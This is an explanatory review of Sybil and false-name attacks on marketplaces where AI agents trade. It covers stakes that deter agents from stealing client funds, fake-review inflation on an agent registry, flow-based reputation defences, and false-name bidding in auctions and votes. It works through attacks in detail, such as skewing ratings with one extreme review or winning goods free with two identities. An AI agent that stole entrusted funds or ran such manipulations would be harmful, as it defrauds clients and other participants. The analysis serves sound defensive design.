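Suppose an agent could steal half of what clients entrust to it (θ = 0.5), earns a 10% fee (f = 0.1), would lose 5% of the entrusted volume by restarting (κ/v = 0.05), and pays 5% a period for locked money (a = 0.05). The stake is then 0.35/0.95, or about 37% of the entrusted volume. For an agent handling $1,000, that is $368. A thief would take $500, lose the $368 stake and pay $50 to restart, leaving $82. An honest agent would earn a $100 fee and pay $18 for the locked money, which also leaves $82.

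The required stake percentage rises as the agent's volume grows because the cost of restarting is fixed. At $10,000 of volume, the same $50 restart cost is only 0.5% of volume, and the required stake reaches almost 42%. The paper therefore uses the largest possible volume to calculate a single stake for all agents.

The formula covers only the current period and leaves out the cost of good work, so the stake it gives can be too low or too high. If doing the $1,000 job well costs $20, the principal needs a stake of $389 before good work pays as much as theft. Future income lowers the required stake, because an honest agent keeps its reputation and a thief loses it.

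Counting future income can greatly reduce the required stake. With the paper's illustrative numbers and a 3% cost of locked money, the current-period formula gives a stake of 61%. Counting all future income reduces this to about 8% in the simple case where reputation hardly changes. In the paper's simulations of slow-moving reputations, some well-established agents did better by stealing when there was no stake, but none did with a stake of 30%. These values are illustrative and were not estimated from a real market, so a platform should not copy the percentages.

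In the simulations, theft was profitable in fewer situations when stakes were higher, when principals valued the future more, and when thieves had to restart from nothing.

All these figures assume that the platform takes the stake after every theft. If it can prove only half of the thefts, the expected loss per dollar of stake falls to 50 cents, and the 37% in the example rises to 0.35/(0.5 − 0.05), or 78%. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to bonds for a related reason: few people online trusted a central authority to decide who had misbehaved. The model also assumes that the score accurately summarizes past work, but fabricated reviews could let a thief rebuild it much faster.

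### What stakes cost honest agents

An honest principal pays to keep the stake locked in every period, while a thief loses it only once. If locking up a dollar costs a per period and the discount factor is β, each dollar of stake costs the honest principal a/(1 − β) over an agent's life. With a at 7.5% and β at 0.95, that is $1.50, more than the dollar a thief would lose, so raising the stake makes theft relatively more attractive. This doesn't lead to more theft in the cases that Gatta and colleagues solve exactly, because they assume that the fee is larger than the cost of locked money. When principals are patient enough for the problem to arise, lifetime fees already outweigh anything an agent could steal. They suspect that a platform demanding costlier collateral could encourage theft.

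Stakes may also make honest agents' work worse. In a model where agents never steal and each principal chooses how much effort to make, effort provably never rises when the required stake goes up, and it may fall. A principal spends money on quality to improve its score and attract more business, but with a higher stake, each extra dollar of business requires more locked money. In the 37% example, the cost of the stake reduces the margin on each dollar from 10 cents to about 8.2, so the principal gains less from a better reputation. The stake doesn't deter this decline in quality, because the principal forfeits it only for theft.

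Effort also tends to increase with the length of an agent's record but to fall as its score rises, because an agent with a nearly perfect score has little left to gain. The most highly rated agents may therefore put in less effort than lower-rated ones.

The researchers advise platforms to set the smallest stake that prevents theft, and to reduce its cost by paying interest on it or accepting assets with few other uses. Platforms can also keep the stake small by limiting what an agent can steal. Under ERC-8183, a proposed standard for hiring agents, the client's payment stays in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work. If escrow lowered the share an agent could steal to 20% from 50%, the stake in the example would fall from 37% to about 5%, but the client would depend on the evaluator's honesty.

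## Can ratings be protected from fake reviewers?

A thief who can buy good reviews doesn't need a new name to escape a bad reputation, and reviews cost almost nothing on ERC-8004, the public registry of AI agents.

Xiong and colleagues collected every rating in the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from their launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found about 155,000 ratings of 34,000 agents. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers left more than 29,000 of these ratings.

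### The price of a good score

The registry's built-in summary of an agent's ratings is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. Suppose an agent has four ratings that average 70. Its owner can raise the average to 90 by sending a single rating of 170 from a second account. The same method can lower a rival's average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

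Capping ratings at 100 makes this harder, though not by much. An agent with n ratings that average m then needs

n(t − m)/(100 − t)

further ratings of 100 to reach a target of t, which comes to eight in the example. Most real agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one more to reach 90. Submitting it costs $0.055 in transaction fees on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Another option is to publish the median rating instead of the average, so that one extreme value has little effect. But an attacker controls the median by submitting more ratings than everyone else, and in the example that takes only five.

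Under the ERC-8004 specification, anyone reading the ratings is supposed to choose which reviewers to count, and services that rate the reviewers are expected to emerge. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not exist yet. Readers also have little else to help them choose, because at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent even one payment of the kind x402 uses.

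So far there is little money to steal by manipulating ratings. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 through x402, which is still 259 times what it costs to change the agent's score.

### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

A new blockchain account usually needs money for transaction fees before it can do anything. Xiong and colleagues looked up who had first sent money to each reviewer, then who had first funded that sender, and so on back to the start of the trail. They flagged reviewers as Sybils if their trails led to the same source.

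| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some agents still had a few ratings after the flagged ones were removed. On Ethereum, the typical score among these agents fell by 11 points, which is consistent with owners buying praise. On BNB Smart Chain it rose by 9 points, so the flagged reviewers there had been lowering scores. Xiong and colleagues did not establish why.

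A shared funder suggests common control but does not prove it. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from one account, giving them all the same first funder. The study excluded smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain) as funders, but exchanges often pay from ordinary accounts. A company might also run several reviewers openly, for example to test whether agents are online. Like the wash-trading filters, the method misses a principal who keeps the accounts' funding separate. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low.

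The behaviour of the largest groups is evidence of coordination. Their members worked through long lists of agents, giving the same few scores with the same labels. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each funder instead of each account. This would probably work against the reviewers they found, who had little reason to hide their funding, but a public rule would give them a reason to hide it.

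### Do AI buyers believe fake praise?

Xiong and colleagues did not test whether manipulated scores changed purchases, but Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) offers some evidence from a simulated market in which AI agents choose between businesses for customers. Some sellers invented credentials, or claimed tens of thousands of satisfied customers and backed the claim with fake reviews. These claims did not change Claude Sonnet 4's choices as the buyer, but two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent more money to sellers that made such claims.

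These models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But the false claims in this test came from the sellers themselves, and an agent that discounts sellers' claims may still trust a number from a public registry. Even a very capable buyer can't tell from a score of 95 who submitted the ratings behind it, so the platform has to protect against fake reviewers in how it calculates the score.

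### Why a rating that treats all accounts alike fails

Christiano (2016) points out in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems rely for protection only on secret algorithms, avoiding high-stakes uses, or outside information that identifies malicious users. A stronger defence would still work after the attacker had read the rules. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that a large class of ratings cannot provide such a defence. Traupman summarises the result as showing that any system is open to Sybil attack if its ratings would stay the same when accounts swapped names.

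The proof uses a simple attack on a platform that calculates one public rating for each account from the record of who rated whom. The attacker creates a Sybil for every account and copies every rating, so if Alice gave Bob five stars, fake Alice gives fake Bob five stars. The fake network then has the same pattern of ratings as the real one. A formula that uses only this pattern must give the attacker's copy of the top-rated seller the same rating as the original.

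Copying every rating is affordable when accounts are cheap, and a real attacker would rarely need to copy them all. Duplicating all 122,798 ratings on Base would cost about $330 at the median fee, plus the cost of registering the fake agents.

A rating can avoid this result if some accounts count for more than others from the start. A platform might pick a few reviewers it trusts, or it can calculate a separate rating for each viewer, starting from the accounts that viewer has already dealt with. An attacker can copy the whole network, including the viewer's account, but the real viewer has never dealt with any of the copies, so they all score zero.

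### Maximum flow

The best-known rating of this personal kind is maximum flow, the most that can pass from one point of a network to another given the capacity of each link. Here, a link's capacity is how much one participant trusts another, measured for example by the value of their past dealings.

In a network adapted from *AgentValve*, A and C are honest, and each trusts an attacker, B, up to a limit of 10. A also trusts C up to 15. B has created four Sybils and given each a link of 1,000. A wants to know how far to trust the first Sybil, B1.

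1. The route A → B → B1 has links of 10 and 1,000, so 10 units can pass. This uses up A's link to B.
2. The route A → C → B → B1 has links of 15, 10 and a remaining 990, so another 10 units can pass. This uses up C's link to B.
3. Every other route would also have to enter through B, and both links into B are full. The maximum flow is 20.

The links from A and C to B limit B1's score to 20, even if B creates 10,000 Sybils or raises the links between them to a million. To raise the score, B has to persuade an honest participant to extend more trust. Other links can also limit the score. If A trusted C only up to 6, the second route would carry 6 units and B1 would score 16.

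Larger networks sometimes require rerouting some of the earlier flow, but the same principle holds. If removing a set of links would cut the viewer off from the target, the combined capacity of those links is a ceiling on the flow. The lowest such ceiling equals the maximum flow. Everything the attacker builds lies behind the links from honest participants, so those links always provide a ceiling.

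*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) used this property to limit an attacker's fake votes to roughly the number of links into the attacker's accounts. Post, Shah and Mislove applied it to online marketplaces in a system called Bazaar, where links come from successful past transactions.

### Protecting a score does not protect a rank

Cheng and Friedman distinguished two kinds of protection against Sybils, the fake accounts an attacker creates. A rating system protects scores if no Sybil can score higher than the attacker could with one account. It protects ranks if the attacker also cannot use Sybils to overtake anyone who was ahead. Buyers usually choose from the top of a list, so rank may matter more.

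Maximum flow protects scores but not ranks, although *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) states that it protects both. Suppose a viewer trusts A up to 4 and B up to 3, while A trusts B up to 4. B scores 7, of which 4 comes through A, and A scores 4. If A withdraws its trust in B, B's score falls to 3 and A takes first place, though its own score stays at 4.

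Counting only the strongest route to each account, instead of adding routes together, would prevent this. Support that reaches B through A can never exceed A's score, so if B scores higher than A, B's strongest route must bypass A, and A cannot cut it. But this rule ignores most of what other participants know, so a seller with one enthusiastic customer would outrank a seller with fifty satisfied ones.

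Stannat and colleagues also identify a weakness that neither kind of protection covers. In the earlier network, B1, B2, B3 and B4 each score 20. If A is willing to risk 20 on any account with that score, the four Sybils can take 80 from A in total.

### How far trust can pass along a chain

Seuken and Parkes (2014) argue in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* that this loss is hard to avoid whenever people act on recommendations. They study participants who do work for each other, such as sharing files, and then report how much they received, with no way for anyone to check the reports.

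In one example, a participant has done 10 units of work for another and received 10 in return, so the two are even. The first participant then creates three fake identities, called Sybils, and reports that each did 10 units of work for it. Under a rating based on maximum flow, each Sybil inherits a score of 10 and can ask for work it never earned.

The possible damage depends on how many newcomers one participant can recommend. If the number is unlimited, an attacker can do a fixed amount of real work and receive an unlimited amount in return through Sybils (fake accounts it controls). Seuken and Parkes prove this for every rating that treats unknown accounts alike, ignores inactive accounts and gives nobody a reason to misreport.

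They therefore propose a rating that keeps a running balance for each direct partner. The balance rises when the partner does work and falls when the partner, or somebody the partner recommended, receives work. Once the balance runs out, the partner's further recommendations no longer count, so an attacker cannot extract work indefinitely.

Even then, an attacker can still gain something. If a recommendation can win a newcomer even one unit of work, an attacker can recommend a Sybil and collect that unit. A platform could prevent this by ignoring recommendations, but then they wouldn't help honest newcomers either. It could instead lower the recommender's score whenever the newcomer receives something, but that would give honest participants a reason not to report good work.

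An earlier version of the theorem, from 2011, ignored the effort of the attacker's initial work. Stannat and colleagues corrected this, with the agreement of Seuken and Parkes. In the corrected version, the problem arises when a second recommendation doesn't weaken the first. Stannat and colleagues suggest that everyone recommended by the same participant should share a fixed amount of trust. This stops the Sybils from multiplying it, but a participant who has found ten good newcomers can give each only a tenth of the help it could give one.

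### Anduin's three ratings

Seuken and Parkes assume that people can invent reports of work for free, but a recorded payment to an outsider costs the payer money. Ramji and colleagues base Anduin on payments. Their data cover 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made between 23 March and 26 August 2026.

Anduin rates a provider that a buyer has never used by looking for another buyer who has paid both that provider and one the first buyer has paid. These payments form a route between the first buyer and the unfamiliar provider, and the capacity of each link is the amount paid over the previous 90 days.

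In the paper's worked case, the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One other buyer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to the candidate, and a second has paid $1 to each. The three ratings give different scores:

- The flow rating is the ordinary maximum flow. Everything has to pass through the buyer's own $4 link, so the candidate scores 4.
- The sum rating considers each of the other buyers separately and adds the results. The first contributes 4, because of the $4 link, and the second contributes 1, for a score of 5.
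- The amplified rating makes a copy of the $4 link for each of the other buyers and lets them share the total. The link's capacity becomes 8, and the candidate scores 8.

The second and third ratings exist because the first produces too many ties. Candidates that use up the buyer's own spending all get the same score, and such ties occurred for 78% of the buyers tested.

### Why a fake rating costs real money

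Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake provider's score cannot exceed what the attacker has paid to outsiders, however many fake buyers (Sybils) the attacker owns. No honest buyer has paid the fake provider, so every route to it passes through a Sybil. A Sybil can be on a route only if it has paid one of the buyer's known providers. Those providers are outsiders, so the attacker cannot recover the money.

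Let m be the total of these payments. Every route crosses one of them, so the maximum flow cannot exceed m. The amplified rating copies only the buyer's own links, so the same limit applies. Under the sum rating, each Sybil contributes at most what it has paid to known providers, so the total again cannot exceed m. The flow rating also cannot exceed what the buyer has spent.

Extra identities can still help an attacker reach the limit. In the worked case, where the buyer has spent $4, suppose a fake candidate has no other support. If one Sybil pays the known provider $8, the candidate earns only 4 points under any of the ratings. If two Sybils split the same $8 equally, the candidate earns 8 points under the sum and amplified ratings, but still 4 under the flow rating. Only the flow rating's scores are therefore Sybil-proof in the strict sense, although all three ratings make fake scores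 expensive.

### Accuracy and attack costs

To measure accuracy, Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from payments up to 21 June 2026. They then looked at 813 buyers who tried an established provider for the first time in the following 30 days, and checked whether each rating had put that provider first out of an average of 381 candidates.

They also calculated the attack cost, the least an attacker must spend to put a fake provider first, or in the top 25, on the lists of all 813 buyers. The main comparison is with collaborative filtering, a standard recommendation method, which here counts how many buyers who share a provider with the buyer receiving the list have paid the candidate.

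| Rating | Chosen provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Overall popularity | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |

The amplified rating is about as accurate as collaborative filtering, but an attacker must spend 23 times as much to reach first place. Popularity looks safest by that measure only because the leading provider had received an enormous number of payments, which an attacker would have to exceed. Reaching the top 25 by popularity costs just $310.

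"Accurate" here means that the rating predicted what buyers chose, and some of those choices may have been bad. The test also leaves out most of the market. Of the 136,646 buyers in the data, only 3,656 bought anything in the 30 days after the cut-off, and the test covers only the 813 of them who tried an established provider for the first time.

Under the amplified rating, first place costs the attacker 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent in total, but this share varies widely between buyers. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place on that buyer's list costs only $291, or 2.3%. An attacker who diverted more than that would make a profit. Extending an attack from the 79 biggest buyers to the remaining 734 costs another $2,769, although those 734 had spent only $3,765. Anduin therefore protects small buyers well, but the biggest buyer, who is the most attractive target,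 is relatively cheap to attack.

### What Anduin's proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. A fraudster could try to exploit this assumption by running one honest, useful service. Suppose the buyer has spent $1 there, and the fraudster sets up 100 Sybils that each pay $1 to the honest service and $1 to a fake one. The fraudster gets all the money back except about $3.40 in fees, at the paper's rate of $0.017 per payment. The fake service's score rises by 100 under the sum and amplified ratings. It rises by only 1 under the flow rating, which is less accurate but much safer in this case because the buyer's own $1 link limits the increase.

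A second assumption is that no honest buyer has paid the fake provider. Ramji and colleagues argue that any such payment would reflect genuine service. But a payment from a cheated customer raises the provider's score as much as one from a satisfied customer. Repeat purchases would be better evidence of satisfaction, but 51% of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment.

The attack costs also include the full amount paid to outsiders, even though the attacker receives whatever those payments buy. If the attacker could use or resell half of what it bought, the net cost of the $8,259 attack would be about $4,130. A company that already buys heavily from popular providers might be able to promote its own service at almost no extra cost by spreading its normal purchases over many wallets.

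Anduin cannot give ratings to a buyer who has made no purchases, because that buyer has no known providers. A new provider likewise has no rating until somebody risks buying from it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a curated list, but then the first purchase again depends on a trusted authority.

### AgentValve's payment limits

*AgentValve* uses maximum flow to limit how much a buyer can pay, not to rank sellers. An agent can pay an unfamiliar seller only if the routes between them have enough unused capacity. In the network with the four Sybils, A could pay B1 up to $20. The payment reserves that capacity until A reports on the result, so B2 cannot use the same $20. The Sybils therefore share one limit, which solves the problem that Stannat and colleagues found in plain maximum flow.

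If A is satisfied, the capacity becomes available again and A gains a direct link to B1 equal to the payment. If A complains, the protocol permanently removes the capacity from every link on the route. If A reports nothing by a deadline, the protocol treats this as a neutral report and restores the capacity without adding a link. The limit on losses therefore depends on buyers noticing bad work in time, because a thief can use the same capacity again if the buyer doesn't complain.

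A malicious buyer could also use complaints about good work to destroy links between honest participants. To get a route into the honest part of the network, the buyer must first pay honest sellers. If the protocol limits each route to H links, the buyer can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between honest participants for each dollar paid to honest sellers. With a limit of four links, that is up to $3 of damage per dollar, and the buyer may also keep the purchased work. Attacks constructed for the paper's tests reached this bound, so it is a realistic worst case.

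A new seller can buy its first link from one of a few trusted accounts, for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. This works like the entry fees that Friedman and Resnick proposed, but the fee matches the amount at risk, so a thief who pays $50 to be trusted with $50 only breaks even. Later links cost a thief less, because they come from satisfied customers. A seller who does $1,000 of good work gains up to $1,000 more capacity and could then steal that much, so a patient thief can still profit.

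In tests with up to 10,000 Sybils, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. But approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, while the median x402 payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent. At those prices, the protocol makes sense only for larger purchases.

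## What happens to auctions and votes when one participant can pose as several?

In an auction or a vote, the rules turn bids or ballots directly into an outcome, so a participant who poses as several may be able to change who wins and what the winner pays. Fake reviews have a less direct effect, because the buyers they mislead still make their own choice.

The simplest auctions still work well when one bidder can pose as several. In a second-price auction for one item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 8. The bidder pays 8 whether they bid 9, 10 or 100, so lying about the value cannot lower the price. An extra bid under another name cannot lower it either, and would raise it if the extra bid were above 8.

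Posing as several bidders becomes a problem when a platform sells several goods together. An agent might need a processor and a dataset for the same hour and have no use for one without the other. A combinatorial auction lets the agent bid on the pair.

### How the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction works

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price idea to combinations of goods. Each bidder states a value for every good or combination it wants. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total stated value, then charges each winner the loss it causes the other bidders:

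payment = what the others could have had without this bidder − what the others have now.

With a single item, this is the second-highest bid, because the runner-up would have won if the winner had stayed away.

Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, explain why honesty is the best strategy for a bidder with one name. The bidder's profit is its own value plus the others' stated values, minus what the others could have had without it. The bidder cannot affect the amount subtracted, so it wants the auctioneer to maximise the sum of its own true value and the others' stated values. The auctioneer does this if the bidder tells the truth.

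Suppose a rival values two goods, A and B, at 12 as a pair and at nothing separately, while an attacker values the pair at 10. If both bid honestly, the rival wins and pays 10. The attacker could win by bidding 13 for the pair, but would then pay 12 for goods it values at 10.

### Winning both goods for nothing

The attacker does much better with two names, one bidding 12 on A and the other bidding 12 on B. Their stated values total 24, so they beat the rival. The auctioneer then works out what each name owes:

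- Without the name that won A, the others could have had 12, either because the rival took both goods or because the other name took B. They have 12 now, since the other name did get B. The payment is 12 − 12 = 0.
- Without the name that won B, the others could again have had 12, and they have 12 now from A. The payment is again 0.

The attacker gets goods worth 10 for nothing, the seller loses the 10 it would have received, and the goods go to the bidder who values them less. Once one name has bid 12 on B, the rival no longer adds anything to the total, so the name bidding on A appears to displace nobody. The same is true with the two names swapped. Ausubel and Milgrom describe the same attack on a sale of two spectrum licences, where a bidder who values the pair at $1 billion wins it for free against a rival who would pay $2 billion.

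The attack carries some risk. If a third bidder offers 11 for A alone, the attacker has to pay 11 under its first identity and loses 1. The attacker therefore needs a fair idea of what others will bid, which repeated auctions could provide.

Bidders who would have won anyway can also save money this way, sometimes without misstating their values. In an example from *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002), a bidder values each good at 7 and the pair at 14. Against the same rival, this bidder pays 12 under one name, but 10 under two names that each bid 7 and pay 5 for one good.

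### Why a better payment formula does not help

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no combinatorial auction is always both efficient and false-name-proof, which they define to include honest bidding. An efficient auction allocates the goods so that their total value is highest. The proof assumes that such an auction exists and compares three situations. In each, a rival values two goods at 12 together and at nothing separately.

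1. Two separate buyers value one good each, at 7. They should win, because 14 is more than 12. The buyer of A would still have won with any bid above 5, so the auction cannot charge more than 5. If it did, the buyer would have a reason to bid less. The same goes for the buyer of B.
2. One buyer values each good at 7 and the pair at 14. This buyer should win both, and the auction can charge at most 10. Otherwise the buyer would pose as the two buyers in the first situation.
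3. One buyer values each good at 5.50 and the pair at 11. The rival should win. But this buyer can claim to value the goods at 7 each, win both for at most 10, and make a profit of at least 1 by lying.

The auction fails in at least one of the three situations because it can't distinguish two real buyers from one buyer using two names. Both can submit identical bids, so the auction has to give them identical terms.

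### When VCG is safe

Yokoo and colleagues also show that VCG is false-name-proof if the presence of other bidders never increases the amount that new bidders add to the total value. The attack violates this condition. When only the rival is present, adding the name that bids on A leaves the total at 12. When the name that bids on B is also present, adding the A name raises the total from 12 to 24.

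The condition holds if the goods are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one good never makes anyone want less of another. It also holds for identical units if each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. If the rival valued A and B at 6 each, the attacker's two names would pay 6 each, or 12 for goods worth 10.

Ausubel and Milgrom point out that one bidder who needs a combination of goods may be enough to make an auction vulnerable to bidders who pose as several. A platform could accept only bids that treat goods as substitutes, but then an agent that needs both a processor and a dataset might have to pay for one without getting the other.

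The other safe designs also have drawbacks. A platform can always sell everything as one bundle in a second-price auction, but in the first situation above, the rival would then get both goods at a value of 12, although the separate buyers would have got 14 out of them. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a design that did better than a single bundle in simulations, but it does not guarantee an efficient result. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna cite a proof that, under some minor assumptions, no false-name-proof auction of m goods can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the achievable value, which is two thirds for two goods and a fifth for nine. These are worst cases, and a typical sale could go much better.

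### What a second name would have to cost

All these results assume identities are free. In the model of Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, where each identity has a cost, a mechanism that is safe when identities are free remains safe whatever they cost. First- and second-price auctions of a single item are safe with free identities if no bids tie, but VCG auctions for combinations of items are not.

How much a second account must cost to keep an auction safe depends on what is for sale. In the first example, an attacker who already has one account gains 10 by opening a second, so the second account would have to cost more than 10. The bidder who splits an honest bid saves only 2, so a price just above 2 would be enough. A platform with cheap accounts might therefore be safe while it auctions small tasks but become unsafe when it starts selling larger ones.

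False names can also hurt bidders who collude. In a bidding ring, buyers agree not to compete, and the winner shares the savings with the losers. A member can register false bidders as extra losers to collect more of the money. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that no ring can withstand this if it shares out all its savings and always lets the member who values the item most win. A ring can withstand it by paying losers less and destroying the rest of the savings. Some of these rings are still profitable, so false names weaken collusion but don't end it.

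### Can a platform give small buyers a chance?

Some sellers do not want the richest bidder to win every time. A concert organiser, for example, may set a low price and draw lots among everyone willing to pay it. Someone who enters under several names has a better chance of winning, so the lottery is not Sybil-proof.

Pan and colleagues studied auctions of a single good, which may be divisible, where each bidder privately knows how much they value it. They looked for rules that always allocate the whole good, treat all names alike, make honest bidding the best strategy and leave bidders nothing to gain from using Sybils. Only the second-price auction, with ties broken at random, meets all four requirements.

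Their proof considers one bidder facing a crowd who all bid the same lower amount. If the rule gives the crowd some chance of winning, the high bidder can add a Sybil to the crowd and take an equal share of that chance. To deter this, the rule must make the high bidder sufficiently better off when the crowd is smaller. If the crowd's chance never became small, however large the crowd, these advantages would add up like 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. But no bidder can gain more than the item is worth, so the high bidder must be almost certain to win against a large crowd. Pan and colleagues then show that the higher bidder must also win when there are only two bidders, since that bidder could otherwise create the crowd with Sybils.

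A more complicated procedure does not avoid this. If a procedure gives every bidder a strategy that is best whatever the others do, even if that strategy uses Sybils, then a simple auction in which each bidder bids honestly under a single name could produce the same results. That auction would have to be a second-price auction.

More Sybil-proof rules are possible if the platform sells several copies and each buyer wants only one. Pan and colleagues describe such a rule for m copies, which sometimes draws the m winners at random from the top m + 1 bidders. But a ticket reseller wants many copies, so the guarantee does not cover the buyers the organiser is worried about. Other rules become possible if the good sometimes goes unsold. A fixed minimum price is a harmless way to do this, but the paper's lottery-like example sells the good with a probability of only 1 in 4 when there are two bidders,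 and less than 1 in 1,000 when there are ten.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

More designs become possible if Sybils only have to be unprofitable on average, given what a bidder expects of the others. Pan and colleagues suggest giving the item away by lottery when there are two bidders and holding a second-price auction when there are more. Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a bidder with a value of 0.8 faces one rival. The lottery is worth 0.4 to this bidder. Adding a Sybil that bids zero turns the lottery into an auction, which the bidder wins 80% of the time at an average price of 0.4. The auction is worth only 0.32 to the bidder, so adding the Sybil is unprofitable.

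Posing as several bidders would be profitable if the bidder knew that the rival's value was 0.1, because the auction would then bring a sure profit of 0.7. A guarantee that holds on average allows such cases as long as others offset them, whereas the stricter guarantee rules them all out.

A second design from the same paper holds a lottery among everyone willing to pay a set price, and raises that price as the number of bidders grows. A bidder who adds a false name gains another chance to win but also raises the price. With values spread evenly as above, at least two bidders enter the lottery about a quarter of the time, even in a large market. Both designs depend on bidders knowing little about each other, so they are a poor fit for a platform where agents meet repeatedly and can learn what their rivals usually bid.

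### Sellers who bid against their own buyers

A seller can use false names too, a practice called shill bidding. If two buyers value an item at 100 and 70, the seller in a second-price auction can add a bid of 99 and raise the price from 70 to 99. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng, 2025) cites an estimate that about 9% of bidders on eBay Motors were shills and that 22% of listings contained shill bids.

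A shill bid resembles a reserve price, the minimum that a seller will accept, so it is most useful to a seller who learns something after setting the reserve. Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024) show in *Shill-Proof Auctions* that, under standard assumptions about buyers' values, a seller who sees only who is still bidding in an ascending auction with the best possible reserve gains nothing on average from shills. A seller who knows the buyers' values can gain by pushing the price to just below the highest value.

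In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts. A shill bid ends the sale and leaves the seller with the item, so it is useless even to a seller who knows how much each buyer values the item. Komo and colleagues prove that, among auctions where everyone can see every bid, only the Dutch auction has this protection and also earns the seller as much as possible. However, buyers can't simply bid what the item is worth to them, because they have to judge how long to wait. More generally, an auction that maximises revenue can have only two of these three properties: each buyer bids just once, honesty is the best strategy, and the seller gains nothing from shills.

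Komo and colleagues take the number of bidders as fixed, but Zeng lets the seller register any number of them, which creates a problem for auctions that show buyers that number. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, buyers bid closer to their value when they see more rivals. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a buyer with a value of 80 bids 40 against one rival and 72 against nine. A seller with two real buyers can therefore raise the price by registering eight fake ones, without placing a serious bid.

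Zeng's solution is a first-price auction that hides the number of bidders. Fake registrations then don't affect what buyers bid, and shill bids can't raise the price because the winner pays their own bid. Under the standard assumptions, this auction with the right reserve price is essentially the only one that maximises revenue, removes the gain from false names for both buyers and the seller, and never charges a buyer more than the item is worth to them. If the platform shows the number of bidders, Zeng finds that a fixed price is the seller's best shill-proof option under slightly stricter conditions. But if several buyers accept that price and the platform chooses among them by lottery, buyers again gain from using extra names.

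On a platform where agents can register bidders at will, a bidder count does more harm than good, because a seller can easily inflate it and real buyers may act on it. A sealed first-price auction is the safer choice for single items unless the platform can trust its sellers. Buyers' agents would have to estimate the competition for themselves.

### Votes

False identities do more damage to voting than to auctions, because voters pay nothing for the result. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out which rules treat all options alike, never punish anyone for voting and never reward anyone for voting more than once. The rule among these that responds most to voters' preferences draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, it wins. Otherwise a coin flip decides, even if voters favor one option by 100 to 1.

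Even a small cost per extra vote changes this. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, measure the cost, c, as a share of what winning is worth to a voter. Unanimous votes still decide the result. Otherwise, the leading option wins with a probability of

1/2 + c × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote then raises the chance of winning by at most c, which is what the vote costs. If c is 0.15, a lead of one vote wins 65% of the time and a lead of four always wins. In large electorates, close results become rare, so this rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

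The rule stops individuals from gaining by casting extra votes, but groups can still gain. In a 2–2 tie where each extra vote has a cost c of 0.15, two allies can each cast one extra vote and raise their chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists such groups, but it performs badly. If c is 0.1 and each option has at least a third of the support, it picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

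Wagman and Conitzer's example of a cost was the effort of solving a CAPTCHA to open another e-mail account. Agents can now do this for their principals. If an extra vote costs a thousandth of what the outcome is worth, an option is certain to win only if it leads by at least 500 votes. Platforms that want to count votes in the ordinary way must limit each person to one vote.

### Agents that compete as if they were strangers

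In the attacks described so far, one principal coordinates several identities, or Sybils. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that a principal may gain more by letting its Sybils act independently, even in a market where coordinated Sybils bring no advantage.

In one example, each firm in a market chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. A firm that divides its planned output between two names earns nothing extra, because the price depends only on the total. But if it can commit each name to maximise that name's own profit, as a separate firm would, the other firms see more competitors and produce less. This leaves more of the market to the firm behind both names.

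With the paper's numbers, a principal facing ten rival identities earns about 0.69 with one identity and 2.26 with eleven, after paying 0.001 for each identity. The rivals lose, but buyers benefit because 21 independent sellers compete harder than 11, which lowers the margin over cost from 0.83 to 0.45.

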